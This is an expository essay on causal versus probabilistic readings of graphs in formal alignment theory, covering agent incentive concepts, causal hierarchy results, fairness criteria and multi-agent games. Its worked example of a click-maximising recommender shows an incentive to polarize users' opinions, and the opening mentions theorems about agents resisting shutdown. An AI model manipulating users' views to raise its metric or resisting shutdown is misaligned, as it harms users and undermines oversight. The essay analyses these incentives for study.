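# Which formal alignment results need causal assumptions and which need only probabilities

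## Four ways to read a graph, and a test for which one a theorem needs

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Some alignment researchers prove theorems about simplified mathematical models of an agent and its surroundings. They might prove that every agent fitting the model gains nothing by resisting shutdown, or that its behaviour reveals its goals. Many of these models are directed acyclic graphs, which are diagrams of nodes and arrows where following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. Each node stands for a variable, such as the agent's action, the picture on a camera or the reward at the end of the day.

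The meaning of an arrow is less settled. An arrow from X to Y can be a causal claim that changing X would change Y. It can also just reflect the order in which someone chose to write down the probabilities. Both kinds of arrow are drawn the same way. Records of past behaviour can support a claim about probabilities, but a claim about the effect of a change requires an experiment, knowledge of how the system works, or an assumption that nobody can check against the records. Applying a theorem that needs causal arrows to a graph that merely fits the data may therefore give a wrong answer, even if the theorem's proof is valid.

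Four readings of a graph are enough to sort the results. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, with questions about an agent that can press a button and a lamp that may come on.

| Reading | What the graph amounts to | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factorization | One joint distribution, written as a product | How often is the lamp on when the button is down? |
| Policy | One joint distribution for each policy the agent could adopt | How often would the lamp be on if the agent always pressed? |
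| Interventional | Also the distribution that results when anyone sets any variable from outside | How often would the lamp be on if an electrician cut the power? |
| Counterfactual | Also what would have happened in the same case, had a variable been different | The agent pressed and the lamp came on. Would it have come on anyway? |

### Factorization and d-separation

A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of values of the variables V₁, …, Vₙ. By the chain rule of probability, anyone can write it as a product, taking the variables in any order and giving each one's probability conditional on all those before it. Often most of the earlier variables make no difference. Dropping them leaves each variable with a smaller set of "parents", and the product becomes

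P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of Vᵢ's parents. Draw an arrow from each parent to its child and the result is a Bayesian network. On the factorization reading the graph amounts to this equation and nothing else.

The content of such a graph lies in its missing arrows, because each one is a claim that some variable is irrelevant given others. The rule for finding all the independences that follow is d-separation. A path, for this purpose, is any route between two nodes, with or against the arrows. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the standard conditions under which a set of nodes Z blocks a path between two nodes outside Z:

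- the path contains a chain A → W → B or a fork A ← W → B, and W is in Z; or
- the path contains a collider A → W ← B, and neither W nor any descendant of W is in Z.

If Z blocks every path between X and Y, then X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that factorizes along the graph. Conditioning on a collider can make independent variables dependent. For example, two dice are independent, but someone who knows their sum can work out one from the other. The d-separation rule follows from the product formula alone, so a proof that only applies it to the graph of a joint distribution makes no causal assumption.

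Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply exactly the same independences. The graphs X → Z → Y, X ← Z ← Y and X ← Z → Y are equivalent because each implies only that X is independent of Y given Z. The collider X → Z ← Y instead implies that X and Y are independent as long as Z is unknown. In general, two graphs are Markov equivalent when they link the same pairs of nodes and have the same colliders among triples whose outer nodes are not linked. Data from the joint distribution cannot be evidence for one equivalent graph over another.

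Even graphs that are not equivalent can fit the same distribution. The essay *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal* starts from a table of joint probabilities for rain, a sprinkler, a wet pavement and a slippery one. A textbook algorithm that takes the variables in the order rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery returns a graph whose arrows make causal sense. If the algorithm takes "wet" first and "rain" last, it returns a graph with arrows from the wet pavement to the rain. Both graphs are correct factorizations, and both put the chance of rain at 1/4. But if they are read causally, they give different predictions for what happens when someone covers the pavement to keep it dry. The first graph leaves the chance of rain at 1/4, while the second greatly lowers it.

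### Influence diagrams and the policy reading

Decision analysts developed the influence diagram to represent a choice under uncertainty. It has chance nodes, decision nodes and utility nodes, and an arrow into a decision marks something the agent knows when it chooses. A decision node comes without probabilities. The agent supplies them by adopting a policy π, a rule that gives its action, or probabilities over actions, for each thing it may observe. With a single decision D, every policy then yields a joint distribution

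P_π(v) = π(d | pa_D) · ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), the product running over all variables other than D.

The best policy is the one with the highest expected utility under its own P_π. The policy reading assumes only that the other factors stay fixed as π varies. A classical influence diagram is enough to represent this. Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), show that such a diagram determines one joint distribution of the chance variables for each choice of the decisions, and they judge it adequate for making decisions under uncertainty.

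A single joint distribution does not determine what would happen under a new policy. Suppose a log records whether an operator pressed a button and whether a lamp was on. The operator pressed half the time, and on 90 per cent of occasions the lamp was either on with a press or off without one. The button may work the lamp, or the lamp may come on by itself half the time and the operator may tend to press on seeing it. Both explanations fit the log equally well. But if the operator starts pressing every time, the lamp will be on 90 per cent of the time under the first explanation and 50 per cent under the second.

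### Setting a variable from outside

The interventional reading extends this kind of question from the agent's decision to every variable. Its usual foundation is the structural causal model, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define by four ingredients: background variables U, modelled variables V, a probability distribution over U, and for each Vᵢ a function

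vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ).

All the randomness comes from the background noise, and once the noise has its values, the functions determine everything else. Everitt and colleagues require the noise terms of different variables to be independent. Bareinboim and colleagues also let variables share noise terms, which is how they represent confounding, a common cause that the graph leaves out.

An intervention, written do(X=x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves all the other functions alone. If the noise terms are independent, the effect on the joint distribution is easy to write down. It is the *truncated factorization*:

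P(v | do(X=x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), over all variables other than X,

for every v in which X has the value x, and zero for every other v. Conditioning on X=x works differently. It keeps the factor for X, and so it also changes what one should believe about the causes of X. Intervention deletes that factor.

Reversing an arrow in a graph can leave the joint distribution unchanged but change the effect of an intervention. Let X be a fair coin and let Y copy it with probability 0.9. The two outcomes in which they agree each have probability 0.45, and the two in which they differ each have probability 0.05. Tossing Y first and letting X copy it with probability 0.9 gives the same joint distribution, so X → Y and Y → X are both correct factorizations. Under X → Y, the intervention do(X=1) deletes P(x) and leaves P(y | X=1), so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.9. Under Y → X, it deletes P(x | y) and leaves P(y),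 so the same probability is 0.5. Bareinboim and colleagues give a three-variable version with a chain from X through Z to Y and its exact reversal. If each link copies with probability 0.9, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.82 in the chain from X to Y and 0.5 in its reversal.

Adding an agent does not determine which way the arrow between the coins points. Suppose the agent sees X and guesses Y, with a utility of 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. Nothing the agent does affects either coin, so any given policy produces the same joint distribution of X, Y and the guess under either arrow, and the best policy in both cases is to guess that Y equals X. But P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.9 or 0.5 depending on the arrow. Under the policy reading, only the effects of the agent's decision are causal, and the rest of the graph just describes a probability distribution.

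Confounding can make a drug that lowers overall survival look beneficial. In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant patients develop hypertension, and physicians mostly give a drug to patients with hypertension. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. About 74 per cent of those who take it survive, against 32 per cent of those who do not. But if a health official forced everyone to take the drug, 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if the official withheld it from everyone.

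### What would have happened

Yₓ(u) is the value Y takes when the background noise is u and X is set to x. An interventional distribution averages Yₓ(u) over u, for one x at a time. A counterfactual statement compares Yₓ(u) for different values of x at the same u. To evaluate one, we keep only the noise values that fit what happened, change the function for X, and recompute the outcome. In the medical example, the patients who went untreated and died would have had about a 2 per cent chance of surviving with the drug. No trial could measure this directly, because nobody can give the drug to the same patients after they have died.

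Two causal models can give the same results for every experiment on X and Y but different answers to a counterfactual question. Let X be a fair coin. In one model, Y is a second fair coin with no connection to X. In the other, Y is X xor a second fair coin N, so Y is 1 exactly when X and N differ. Setting X to 0 or 1 leaves Y at even odds in both models, and setting Y never affects X, so no experiment on the two variables distinguishes the models. Suppose we observe X=1 and Y=1, and ask what Y would have been if X had been 0. In the unconnected model, Y would still have been 1. In the xor model, the observation implies that N was 0, so Y would have been 0. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) works through a relabelled version of the xor model. The probability that Y would be 1 with X set to 1 and 0 with X set to 0 is 1/2 in the xor model and zero in the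 unconnected model.

Experiments can nonetheless measure some counterfactual quantities. *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (Yang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of the effect of a diet on people who would naturally have chosen another one, which a special form of randomization can sample. No randomized experiment can measure the quantity that separates the two coin models. The paper also lists the assumptions that one graph, a fork from X to Z and Y, encodes under each reading. As a Bayesian network, it encodes a single product formula. As a causal network, it adds equations such as P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x) and P(x | do(z)) = P(x). As a counterfactual network, it also makes the pair of potential values of Z independent of the pair of potential values of Y. Each addition lets us answer more questions but is harder to refute with data.

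### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such pairs of models are the rule. They distinguish an observational, an interventional and a counterfactual level, with the policy reading falling between the lower two. For a given model, a level *collapses* to a lower one when every other model that agrees with it on the lower level also agrees with it on the higher. Their causal hierarchy theorem is that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such models has a collapse with probability zero. The interventional level never collapses to the observational one, since for every model there is another with the same joint distribution but different interventional distributions. The counterfactual level can collapse to the interventional one in exceptional cases. If X is a fair coin and Y always equals X, experiments determine every counterfactual,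 because no noise remains in which models could differ.

Ibeling and Icard use topology to reach a similar result. Their result implies that no statistical procedure can verify an assumption strong enough to derive counterfactuals from experiments in general, even when the time order of the variables is known.

The theorem covers all models with the given variables, so it does not rule out causal inference under assumptions. Someone who knows that a graph is causal and omits no common cause can start from the joint distribution and compute the distribution under any intervention by truncated factorization. The extra information is the causal reading of the graph, which has to come from outside the data.

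### Causality for influence diagrams, with fewer interventions

Giving every arrow in a decision problem a causal meaning is a strong assumption, and Heckerman and Shachter make a weaker one. They start from acts, states of the world and consequences, where the act and the state together determine the consequence. A variable is *responsive* to a decision if, in some possible state of the world, different acts would give it different values. A set C of variables is a cause of x, with respect to the available decisions, if it is a minimal set such that x cannot differ between two acts in the same state unless something in C differs too. What counts as a cause therefore depends on which acts are available. In a cylinder with a movable top, pressure is a cause of volume when someone places weights on the top, but volume is a cause of pressure when someone instead clamps the top at a chosen height,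 which can't be done at the same time.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) summarizes Heckerman and Shachter's condition for a diagram to be causal enough: any variable that a decision affects must be a descendant of that decision. An ordinary influence diagram may fail even this. Heckerman and Shachter give the example of a bet on a fair coin. The chance of winning is 1/2 whatever the bet, so a diagram for choosing how to bet needs no arrow from the bet to the win. Yet the bet does affect the win, because however the coin lands, the other bet would have reversed the result. This is the xor model again, with the win depending jointly on bet and coin.

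Heckerman and Shachter's remedy is *canonical form*, in which every variable downstream of a decision is a deterministic function of its parents. The uncertainty moves into variables that no decision affects, such as whether a patient is the sort who follows a doctor's advice, defies it or ignores it. These diagrams can answer counterfactual questions and express whatever structural causal models can. Heckerman and Shachter therefore need fewer interventions but stronger causal assumptions, since responsiveness compares two acts in the same state of the world and so is already counterfactual.

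Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, formulates causality without counterfactuals. He adds a *regime indicator* F for a treatment T. F has no probability distribution. It is 1 if someone imposes the treatment, 0 if someone withholds it, and idle if T arises in the ordinary way. He expresses the claim that records of T and an outcome Y are a sound guide to action as the condition that Y is independent of F given T, meaning that once the treatment is known, it makes no difference to the outcome whether it arose naturally or by intervention. Ordinary d-separation works on graphs that include such indicators, and for Dawid the independences it yields are the graph's entire causal content. An arrow between two ordinary variables does not imply that one affects the other. He stresses that a graph can fit the observational data even if the version with indicators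 is wrong. He also points out that solving a decision problem requires only a distribution P_a for each available action a.

Indicators also show how the readings differ by degree. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) reformulates Dawid's graphs so that only some variables need well-defined interventions. An indicator on the agent's decision alone, with the possible policies as its values, gives the policy reading, while indicators on every variable give the interventional one. A theorem may well need something in between, such as interventions only on a shutdown button.

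### The two-model test

One can test which reading a theorem needs by constructing two models that satisfy its hypotheses and agree on everything in the weaker reading but differ on the stronger one. If the theorem's conclusions about the two models differ, it cannot be correctly restated in the weaker terms. Bareinboim and colleagues connect this idea to identifiability, the question of whether data and assumptions determine a causal quantity, and to Padoa's method in logic. Padoa's method shows that a term cannot be defined from the others by giving two structures that agree on all the other terms but disagree on that one.

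The agent that guesses a coin illustrates the test. The claim "seeing X is worth 0.4 to the agent" means that seeing X raises its accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent. This is true under both X → Y and Y → X, so it needs only probabilities. The claim "forcing X to 1 makes Y=1 more likely" is true under only one of these arrows, so it needs the interventional reading. The claim "Y would have been different had X been different" needs the counterfactual reading, because its truth value differs between the unconnected coins and the xor model even though they agree on every intervention.

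To prove that a reading is too weak, it is enough to find two models that agree on everything the reading supplies but differ in the theorem's verdict. Proving that a reading is strong enough requires showing that no such pair exists, usually by writing the verdict as a function of quantities the reading already supplies. The causal hierarchy theorem guarantees many models that agree at a lower level and differ at a higher one, but it proves neither result, because the differences may not affect the theorem being tested. That theorem's hypotheses also matter, since a theorem restricted to deterministic environments may concern only the exceptional models in which the levels collapse.

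### Definitions, proofs and data

A theorem's proof can use a structural model even when its statement doesn't need one. Everitt and colleagues call an observation *material* if losing it would lower the best utility the agent can attain. To show that their graphical test for this cannot be improved, they construct structural models with functions and noise, yet they note that the result does not require a causal diagram. These are consistent because functions and noise can generate any factorized distribution, if the functions are chosen to reproduce each conditional probability. A structural model in a proof may therefore be just a convenient way to build a distribution, so the two-model test applies to the theorem's statement rather than its proof.

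The effect of giving the drug to everyone is an interventional quantity by definition, but whether it can be estimated from data is a separate question. Someone who knows the equations can compute the survival rate of 25 per cent directly. Someone with records that include hypertension can recover it too. All the treated patients with hypertension survive, as do about 1.6 per cent of the treated patients without it, and weighting these rates by each group's share of the population (23.75 and 76.25 per cent) gives 25 per cent. Without the hypertension column, the records may not be enough to determine the rate. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models with a hidden common cause that have the same causal graph and the same joint distribution, yet setting X to 1 makes the probability of Y=1 equal to 5/8 in one model and 1/4 in the other.

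A theorem about optimal policies can therefore state little and still be hard to apply. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, observe that an agent that already knows the dynamics of its environment can find the best policy with standard planning algorithms. Learning those dynamics from another agent's records is harder, because that agent may have acted on information the records omit. The log of the button and the lamp is the simplest example. The operator's best policy depends only on the distributions P_π, which can't be determined from the log however many entries are added.

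## Agent incentives: what an agent wants to know, respond to and control

Everitt and colleagues study an agent that makes one decision D to maximize its expected total utility U, and ask how each other variable matters to it. Decision analysts already had two concepts for this, the value of observing a variable and the value of controlling it. Both measure what the agent would gain from an ability, whether or not it has that ability. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out that a chess program would always gain from controlling whether its opponent resigns, and that a pilot would gain from knowing the altitude even if the altitude sensors were beyond repair. Neither fact helps to predict what the program or the pilot will do. Two newer concepts, response incentives and instrumental control incentives, therefore take into account what the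 agent can actually observe and affect.

Each concept has a graphical test. A graph *admits* an incentive on X if at least one model with that graph has the incentive. A negative result therefore rules out the incentive in every model with that graph, whatever the model's functions and probabilities, while a positive result shows only that the incentive is possible. The table lists the tests and the weakest reading that each concept needs. The "trimmed graph" is the influence diagram without the arrows into D from observations that cannot help the agent.

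| Concept | Question about a variable X | A graph admits it if and only if | Weakest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent do better if it saw X before deciding? | X is d-connected to a utility that D affects, given D and the other observations | Policy |
| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, could a change to X change the decision? | the trimmed graph has a directed path from X to D | Counterfactual |
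| Value of control | Would the agent do better if it could also choose X? | the trimmed graph has a directed path from X to a utility | Interventional |
| Instrumental control incentive | Does the decision make a difference to utility by way of X? | the graph has a directed path from D through X to a utility | Counterfactual, but interventional in many graphs |

### Value of information

Let X be a variable that the decision doesn't affect. It has value of information if the best policy that can use X has a higher expected utility than the best policy that cannot.

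In one of the two main examples from Everitt and colleagues, a university uses a model to predict the grades of new students, and the model's utility is its accuracy. A student's race affects which high school they attend, the school affects their education, and their education affects their grade. The model's inputs are the student's high school and gender, and gender affects nothing else in the diagram. High school has value of information because it is connected to the grade through education. Education and the grade itself also have value of information, since using them as inputs would improve the predictions, but they aren't available to the model. Gender has no value of information. Race has none either, because it provides no further information about the grade once the high school is given.

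One half of the proof shows that the test identifies every useful variable. If D and the other observations block every path from X to the utilities that D affects, then learning X does not change the expected value of those utilities for any decision. A policy that ignores X can therefore do as well as one that uses it.

To prove the other half, it is enough to build one model with the given graph in which seeing X raises the agent's expected utility. The construction uses an unblocked path from X to the utility. Each fork on the path emits a random sign, +1 or −1, and the nodes in chains copy the sign they receive. Each collider multiplies the two signs that reach it and passes the product down to something the agent observes. The utility is the last sign multiplied by a decision of +1 or −1, so an agent that sees X can work out the last sign and get a utility of 1 every time. Without X,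 it gets 0 on average. Everitt and colleagues believe theirs is the first correct proof of this half. A 1999 attempt by Nielsen and Jensen showed only that the utility depends on X, which isn't enough. If U = X + D, for example, the utility depends on X but the best decision is the same for every value of X.

None of this involves an intervention on X. Value of information compares the best policy in a larger class with the best in a smaller one, and the distributions for the larger class follow from those for the smaller. Suppose π gives every action some chance in every situation, and π′ also takes X into account. Then

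P_π′(v) = P_π(v) · π′(d | pa_D, x) / π(d | pa_D),

because only the factor for the decision changes. Two models that agree on the distribution under every policy therefore agree on the value of information, whichever way the arrows among the chance variables point. This is why Everitt and colleagues can remark in a footnote that the result needs no causal diagram. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* defines the same quantity from conditional probabilities and policies alone, without functions or noise. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) works with a decision tree instead of a causal graph. One example there is a buyer who can't tell a good car from a lemon. The paper measures the value of information as a ratio, and the value of a perfect inspection comes out as 2.

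But a single joint distribution isn't enough to determine the value of information. Suppose the records show a player who sees a fair coin, always calls it correctly and always receives a dollar. Seeing the coin is worth 50 cents to the player if the dollar is a prize for calling correctly, and nothing if the player would receive it whatever they called. Both explanations fit the records, so the factorization reading is too weak, and the policy reading is the weakest that suffices.

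### Response incentives

Fixing a policy turns the influence diagram into an ordinary structural causal model. Let D(ε) be the decision when the background noise is ε, and D_x(ε) the decision under the same noise when someone sets X to x. A policy *responds* to X if D_x(ε) differs from D(ε) for some x and some ε. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that the intervention comes too late for the agent to choose a new policy. The decision may still change because the policy's inputs change.

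For the grade predictor, the test removes the arrow from gender to the prediction because gender cannot help predict the grade. The remaining graph has a directed path from race through high school to the prediction, so both race and high school can have a response incentive. An accurate predictor may therefore respond to race through high school, even though race has no value of information in this example.

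The proof builds on the one for value of information. Some optimal policy ignores all observations that cannot help. If removing the links from those observations to D leaves no directed path from X to D, changing X cannot alter anything this policy uses, so X has no response incentive. If a path remains, the last node before D is an observation that is essential in some model. When the nodes on the path pass on the value of X in that model, every optimal policy responds to X.

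### Value of control and instrumental control

A variable X has positive value of control if the agent's best expected utility would rise if it could replace the function that generates X with any other function of the same parents and noise. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe Mr Jones, who consults a weather forecast before deciding whether to water his lawn. He could benefit from controlling the weather, which affects the grass directly, and from making the forecast more accurate, which would improve his decision. He gains nothing from controlling whether his newspaper arrives. The trimmed graph has directed paths to the grass from the weather and the forecast, but none from the newspaper.

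An instrumental control incentive also requires that the agent be able to affect X. Mr Jones can't change the weather, so he has no such incentive on it. The formal definition uses a nested counterfactual. Let X_d be the value X would have had if the decision had been d. Then U_{X_d} is the utility that results when X takes this value but the agent's actual decision stays in place everywhere else. X has an instrumental control incentive in a situation pa_D if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision d gives

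E[U_{X_d} | pa_D] ≠ E[U | pa_D].

Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe this as giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy affects utility.

The other main example is a system that chooses posts for a social media user and aims for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. Suppose a polarizing post leaves the user with polarized opinions with probability 0.8, and a moderate one with probability 0.2. The user clicks on polarizing posts with probability 0.9 if polarized and 0.5 otherwise, and on moderate posts with probability 0.6 in either case. The polarizing post is the better choice, with a click probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. If the user saw that post but had the opinions that a moderate post would have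 produced, the click probability would fall to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. The difference means the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

In this diagram, only the influenced opinions and the clicks lie on a directed path from the decision to the utility. The user's original opinions may have value of control, but the posts come too late to change them. If the decision cannot affect X, or X cannot affect the utility, then U_{X_d} always equals U and there is no incentive. To prove the converse, Carey and colleagues let every variable on a path from D through X to the utility copy the one before it. The best decision is then 1, which gives a utility of 1, but the utility would be 0 if X took the value it would have had under a decision of 0.

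### Models that agree under every policy

Information can travel along an arrow in either direction, but influence travels only forwards. Rain makes the ground wet and not the reverse, though each is evidence of the other. Reversing an arrow therefore doesn't affect value of information, but it may affect the other three concepts. Everitt and colleagues show this in an appendix with two pairs of diagrams.

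In the first pair, the decision D is 0 or 1, and X copies it. One diagram has an arrow from X to the utility, with U = X + D, while the other has no such arrow, with U = 2D. Since X always equals D, the two models give the same joint distribution under every policy, and the best decision in both is 1, which gives a utility of 2. But if D stayed at 1 and X took the value it would have had under D = 0, the utility would fall to 1 in the first model and stay at 2 in the second, so only the first has an instrumental control incentive on X.

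X can also have positive value of control in the first model, depending on the values it can take. If X can only be 0 or 1, choosing D = 1 already makes X as high as possible, so controlling it adds nothing. If X can also be 2, controlling it raises the best utility from 2 to 3 in the first model and makes no difference in the second.

Let D be the choice of post, X the user's opinion and U the number of clicks. A company could try every recommendation policy and record the opinions and clicks that follow. It could not tell from these records whether the changed opinions produce some of the clicks or are a side effect of posts that would have produced the clicks anyway. To find out, it would have to change opinions without changing the posts, or know how users decide what to click on.

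The diagrams in the second pair differ in the direction of one arrow. In the first, Y is a random bit, X copies Y, and the agent sees X. In the second, X is the random bit and Y copies X. For example, X could be a light, with Y as the switch that controls it in the first diagram and an indicator that copies it in the second. Everitt and colleagues use the utility U = X + D, which makes the best decision always 1, so neither model has a response incentive, although the first graph admits one. That incentive appears if X is 1 with probability 1/2 and the utility is X, plus 1 if the decision matches X. The best policy is then to match X, with an expected utility of 1.5.

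The two models have the same joint distribution under every policy, but Y has different incentives in each. If Y is the switch, flipping it changes the light and therefore the decision, so Y has a response incentive. Y also has positive value of control, because leaving the switch on would raise the expected utility to 2. If Y is the indicator, changing it affects neither the light nor the decision, so Y has neither incentive.

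The value of information is the same in both models. Without seeing X, the agent's best expected utility is 1, so seeing X adds 0.5. Once the agent sees X, also seeing Y adds nothing. The d-separation test gives the same result, because X blocks the path from Y to the utility whether X is the middle of a chain or a fork.

Heckerman and Shachter's weaker causal condition constrains only what lies downstream of the decision. It holds for all four diagrams, so it cannot distinguish the two diagrams in either pair. Everitt, Fox and colleagues argue that inferring most types of incentive requires a causal model, but leave open which types strictly need one. The two pairs settle this question for three of the four concepts.

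The interventional reading is also enough for value of control. A new function for X changes only one factor in the product, P(x | pa_X). Anyone who knows the graph and the distributions under intervention can therefore compute the best utility with and without control of X.

### When experiments cannot detect a response incentive

Response incentives need more than this. No experiment can distinguish the two coin models described earlier. In both, X is a fair coin. The second variable, O, is another fair coin in one model and X xor a fair coin N in the other. The agent sees O and earns 1 for matching it.

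The only optimal policy is to match O. X has a response incentive in the xor model, because changing X while N stays the same changes O and therefore the decision, but it has none in the other model. The definition of a response incentive compares decisions at the same ε, and the interventional distributions don't determine that comparison.

The graphical test can also fail under the interventional reading. Setting X doesn't change the probabilities of O in the xor model, so a graph without an arrow from X to O correctly represents every intervention. That graph has no path from X to the decision, so the test would wrongly rule out a response incentive on X. The theorem holds only if a missing arrow means that the function for O doesn't depend on X.

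Someone with only experimental knowledge can check whether setting X changes the *probabilities* of the decision under every optimal policy. If it does, X has a response incentive, but the xor model shows that X can have one even when it doesn't.

The distinction matters for a fairness criterion that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. They call a policy *counterfactually fair* with respect to an attribute A if, for every decision d, every situation pa_D, and every pair of values a and a′,

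P(D_{a′} = d | pa_D, a) = P(D = d | pa_D, a),

whenever pa_D and a can occur together. The left side is a counterfactual, the chance that the same person would have received decision d had their attribute been a′. Carey and colleagues prove that a counterfactually fair optimal policy exists if and only if A has no response incentive.

Suppose A replaces X in the coin example. In the xor model, every individual would have received the opposite decision with the other value of A, so the optimal policy violates counterfactual fairness for everyone. But an auditor who could assign A at random would find the same rate of each decision in both groups, just as in the model where A has no effect. Comparing rates in an experiment can reveal some violations of counterfactual fairness, but equal rates don't prove that a policy is fair.

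Carey and colleagues illustrate the criterion with a hypothetical system that predicts car accidents. Race affects where people live, and address affects the number of recorded accidents. Age affects accidents but not address, and marital status affects neither. The system's only inputs are address and marital status, so it can't respond to age, and an optimal predictor can ignore marital status. Race is the only protected attribute with a possible response incentive. Some critics think the criterion classifies too many decisions as unfair, since address may be a legitimate basis for predicting accidents. A path-specific version would count only the influence of race along paths that someone has judged unfair.

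### When experiments are enough for instrumental control

The calculation with the polarizing posts used only interventional quantities: the probabilities of the user's opinions after each kind of post, and the click probability for each combination of post and opinions. In general, if the best decision is d*, one can often use

E[U_{X_d} | pa_D] = Σ_x P(x | pa_D, do(D=d)) · E[U | pa_D, do(D=d*, X=x)].

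This works if nothing else influences both X and the utility. If they share a cause that the decision cannot affect, such as the user's original opinions, it still works if the model includes that cause. One then applies the formula separately to each group of users with the same original opinions and averages the results.

The formula can fail if the decision affects a variable W that affects the utility both through X and by another route. Suppose an agent can earn 1 by pressing a start button. A lock has a one-bit code W, a key X copies the code, and the agent earns another 1 if the key fits. In one model, the code is a fair coin flip N. In the other, it is N xor the decision. In both models, the code is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the agent does, and every intervention gives the same probabilities.

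The best decision is to press, which gives a utility of 2 because the key always fits. Now suppose the agent still presses, but the key takes the value it would have had without the press. In the first model that value is the same, so the utility stays at 2. In the second, the key no longer fits and the utility falls to 1, so only the second model has an instrumental control incentive on the key. This nested counterfactual requires W to take its actual value in the lock and its alternative value in the key, and no experiment produces both values in the same case.

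Everitt and colleagues equate the nested comparison with Pearl's natural indirect effect, the part of one variable's effect on another that passes through a third. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses the same nested response to design objectives. Whether a designer can estimate this response from experiments depends on the graph. The designer can do so for the simple recommender, but may not be able to if the posts first change the user's mood, and mood affects both opinions and clicks.

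### Is race something one can intervene on?

One objection to this use of causal models is that "setting a person's race" has no clear meaning. It might mean changing an entry on an application form, what an interviewer believes, or the family the person was born into. Changing the form would not affect which high school the applicant attended, so a grade predictor that doesn't see the entry could not respond to the change. Being born into a different family might well have led to a different school. The diagram for the grade predictor has an arrow from race to high school, which makes sense only if setting race means changing the family.

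The objection challenges the claim that a particular model describes real people. It doesn't affect the theorems, which hold in any structural causal model. Whoever draws the arrow can answer the objection by saying which change it represents. Another answer is to intervene on a more clearly defined variable, such as the high school named on an application. That is easy to change, so one can test directly whether a predictor responds to it. Dawid's regime indicators can represent such interventions if they are placed only on variables of this kind.

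We cannot reach the verdict about race without the intervention. The switch and the indicator had the same probabilities under every policy, but only the switch had a response incentive. However much data we have on race, schools and predictions, we still have to decide what the intervention on race is.

The objection does not apply to value of information, which only concerns whether knowing an applicant's race would improve the predictions. But value of information differs from response incentive. For the grade predictor, race has no value of information but can have a response incentive. Carey and colleagues discuss combining the two, so that a decision problem has unfair incentives only if a protected attribute has both. By that standard, their accident predictor has no unfair incentives, even though its predictions may depend on race through address. Anyone who objects to such dependence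 needs the causal concept, response incentive, and must say what a change of race would be.

### Several agents and several decisions

In 2003, Koller and Milch introduced multi-agent influence diagrams, which assign each decision and each utility to one of several agents. Once every agent has a policy, the diagram becomes a Bayesian network from which one can compute each agent's expected utility. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, which *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) defines as a set of policies in which each agent's policy is a best response to the others.

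Finding the equilibria requires only one joint distribution for each combination of policies, which is the policy reading extended to several agents. Two diagrams that agree on all these distributions have the same equilibria, even if some arrows between chance variables are reversed. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, accordingly place Koller and Milch's diagrams at the lowest level of the causal hierarchy. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, credit Koller and Milch with first combining game theory with Pearl's theory of causation. Hammond and colleagues' description fits better, because calculating an equilibrium doesn't depend on interventions on chance variables.

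Hammond and colleagues add those interventions in *causal games*, and add counterfactuals in *structural causal games*. These models let us check whether setting some variable would raise a given agent's payoff in every Nash equilibrium. Suppose two agents see the light from the earlier example, and each receives X, plus 1 if its action matches the light. The equilibrium is the same whether Y is the switch or the indicator, but turning Y on raises the agents' expected payoffs only if Y is the switch.

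With several agents, it also matters whether they learn of an intervention before they choose their policies. Hammond and colleagues represent this by adding a node for each decision rule and for the parameters of every other variable. Arrows among these nodes show which rules depend on which other rules and parameters. The method also requires an assumption about how the agents choose, for example that each plays a best response. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) instead build a game from a structural causal model, in which each move is an intervention on the agents' variables.

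The single-agent tests can mislead when other agents adapt. More information never leaves a lone agent worse off, but an adversary who knows that the agent has it may behave more cautiously, and the agent may do worse as a result. Everitt, Fox and colleagues also describe a learning system in which one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them. The actor aims for a good score, but its action doesn't affect that score through the state of the environment, so under the single-decision definition it has no instrumental control incentive on the state. However, the critic learns to predict rewards, which do depend on the state, so the actor ends up behaving as if it were trying to control the state.

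When an agent makes several decisions, we can treat its whole plan as a single decision, but this loses track of which decision an incentive belongs to. For problems with several decisions, Everitt, Fox and colleagues report a complete graphical test for whether a chance variable has value of information, provided the agent remembers enough. The result still compares policies and doesn't require the arrows between chance variables to be causal.

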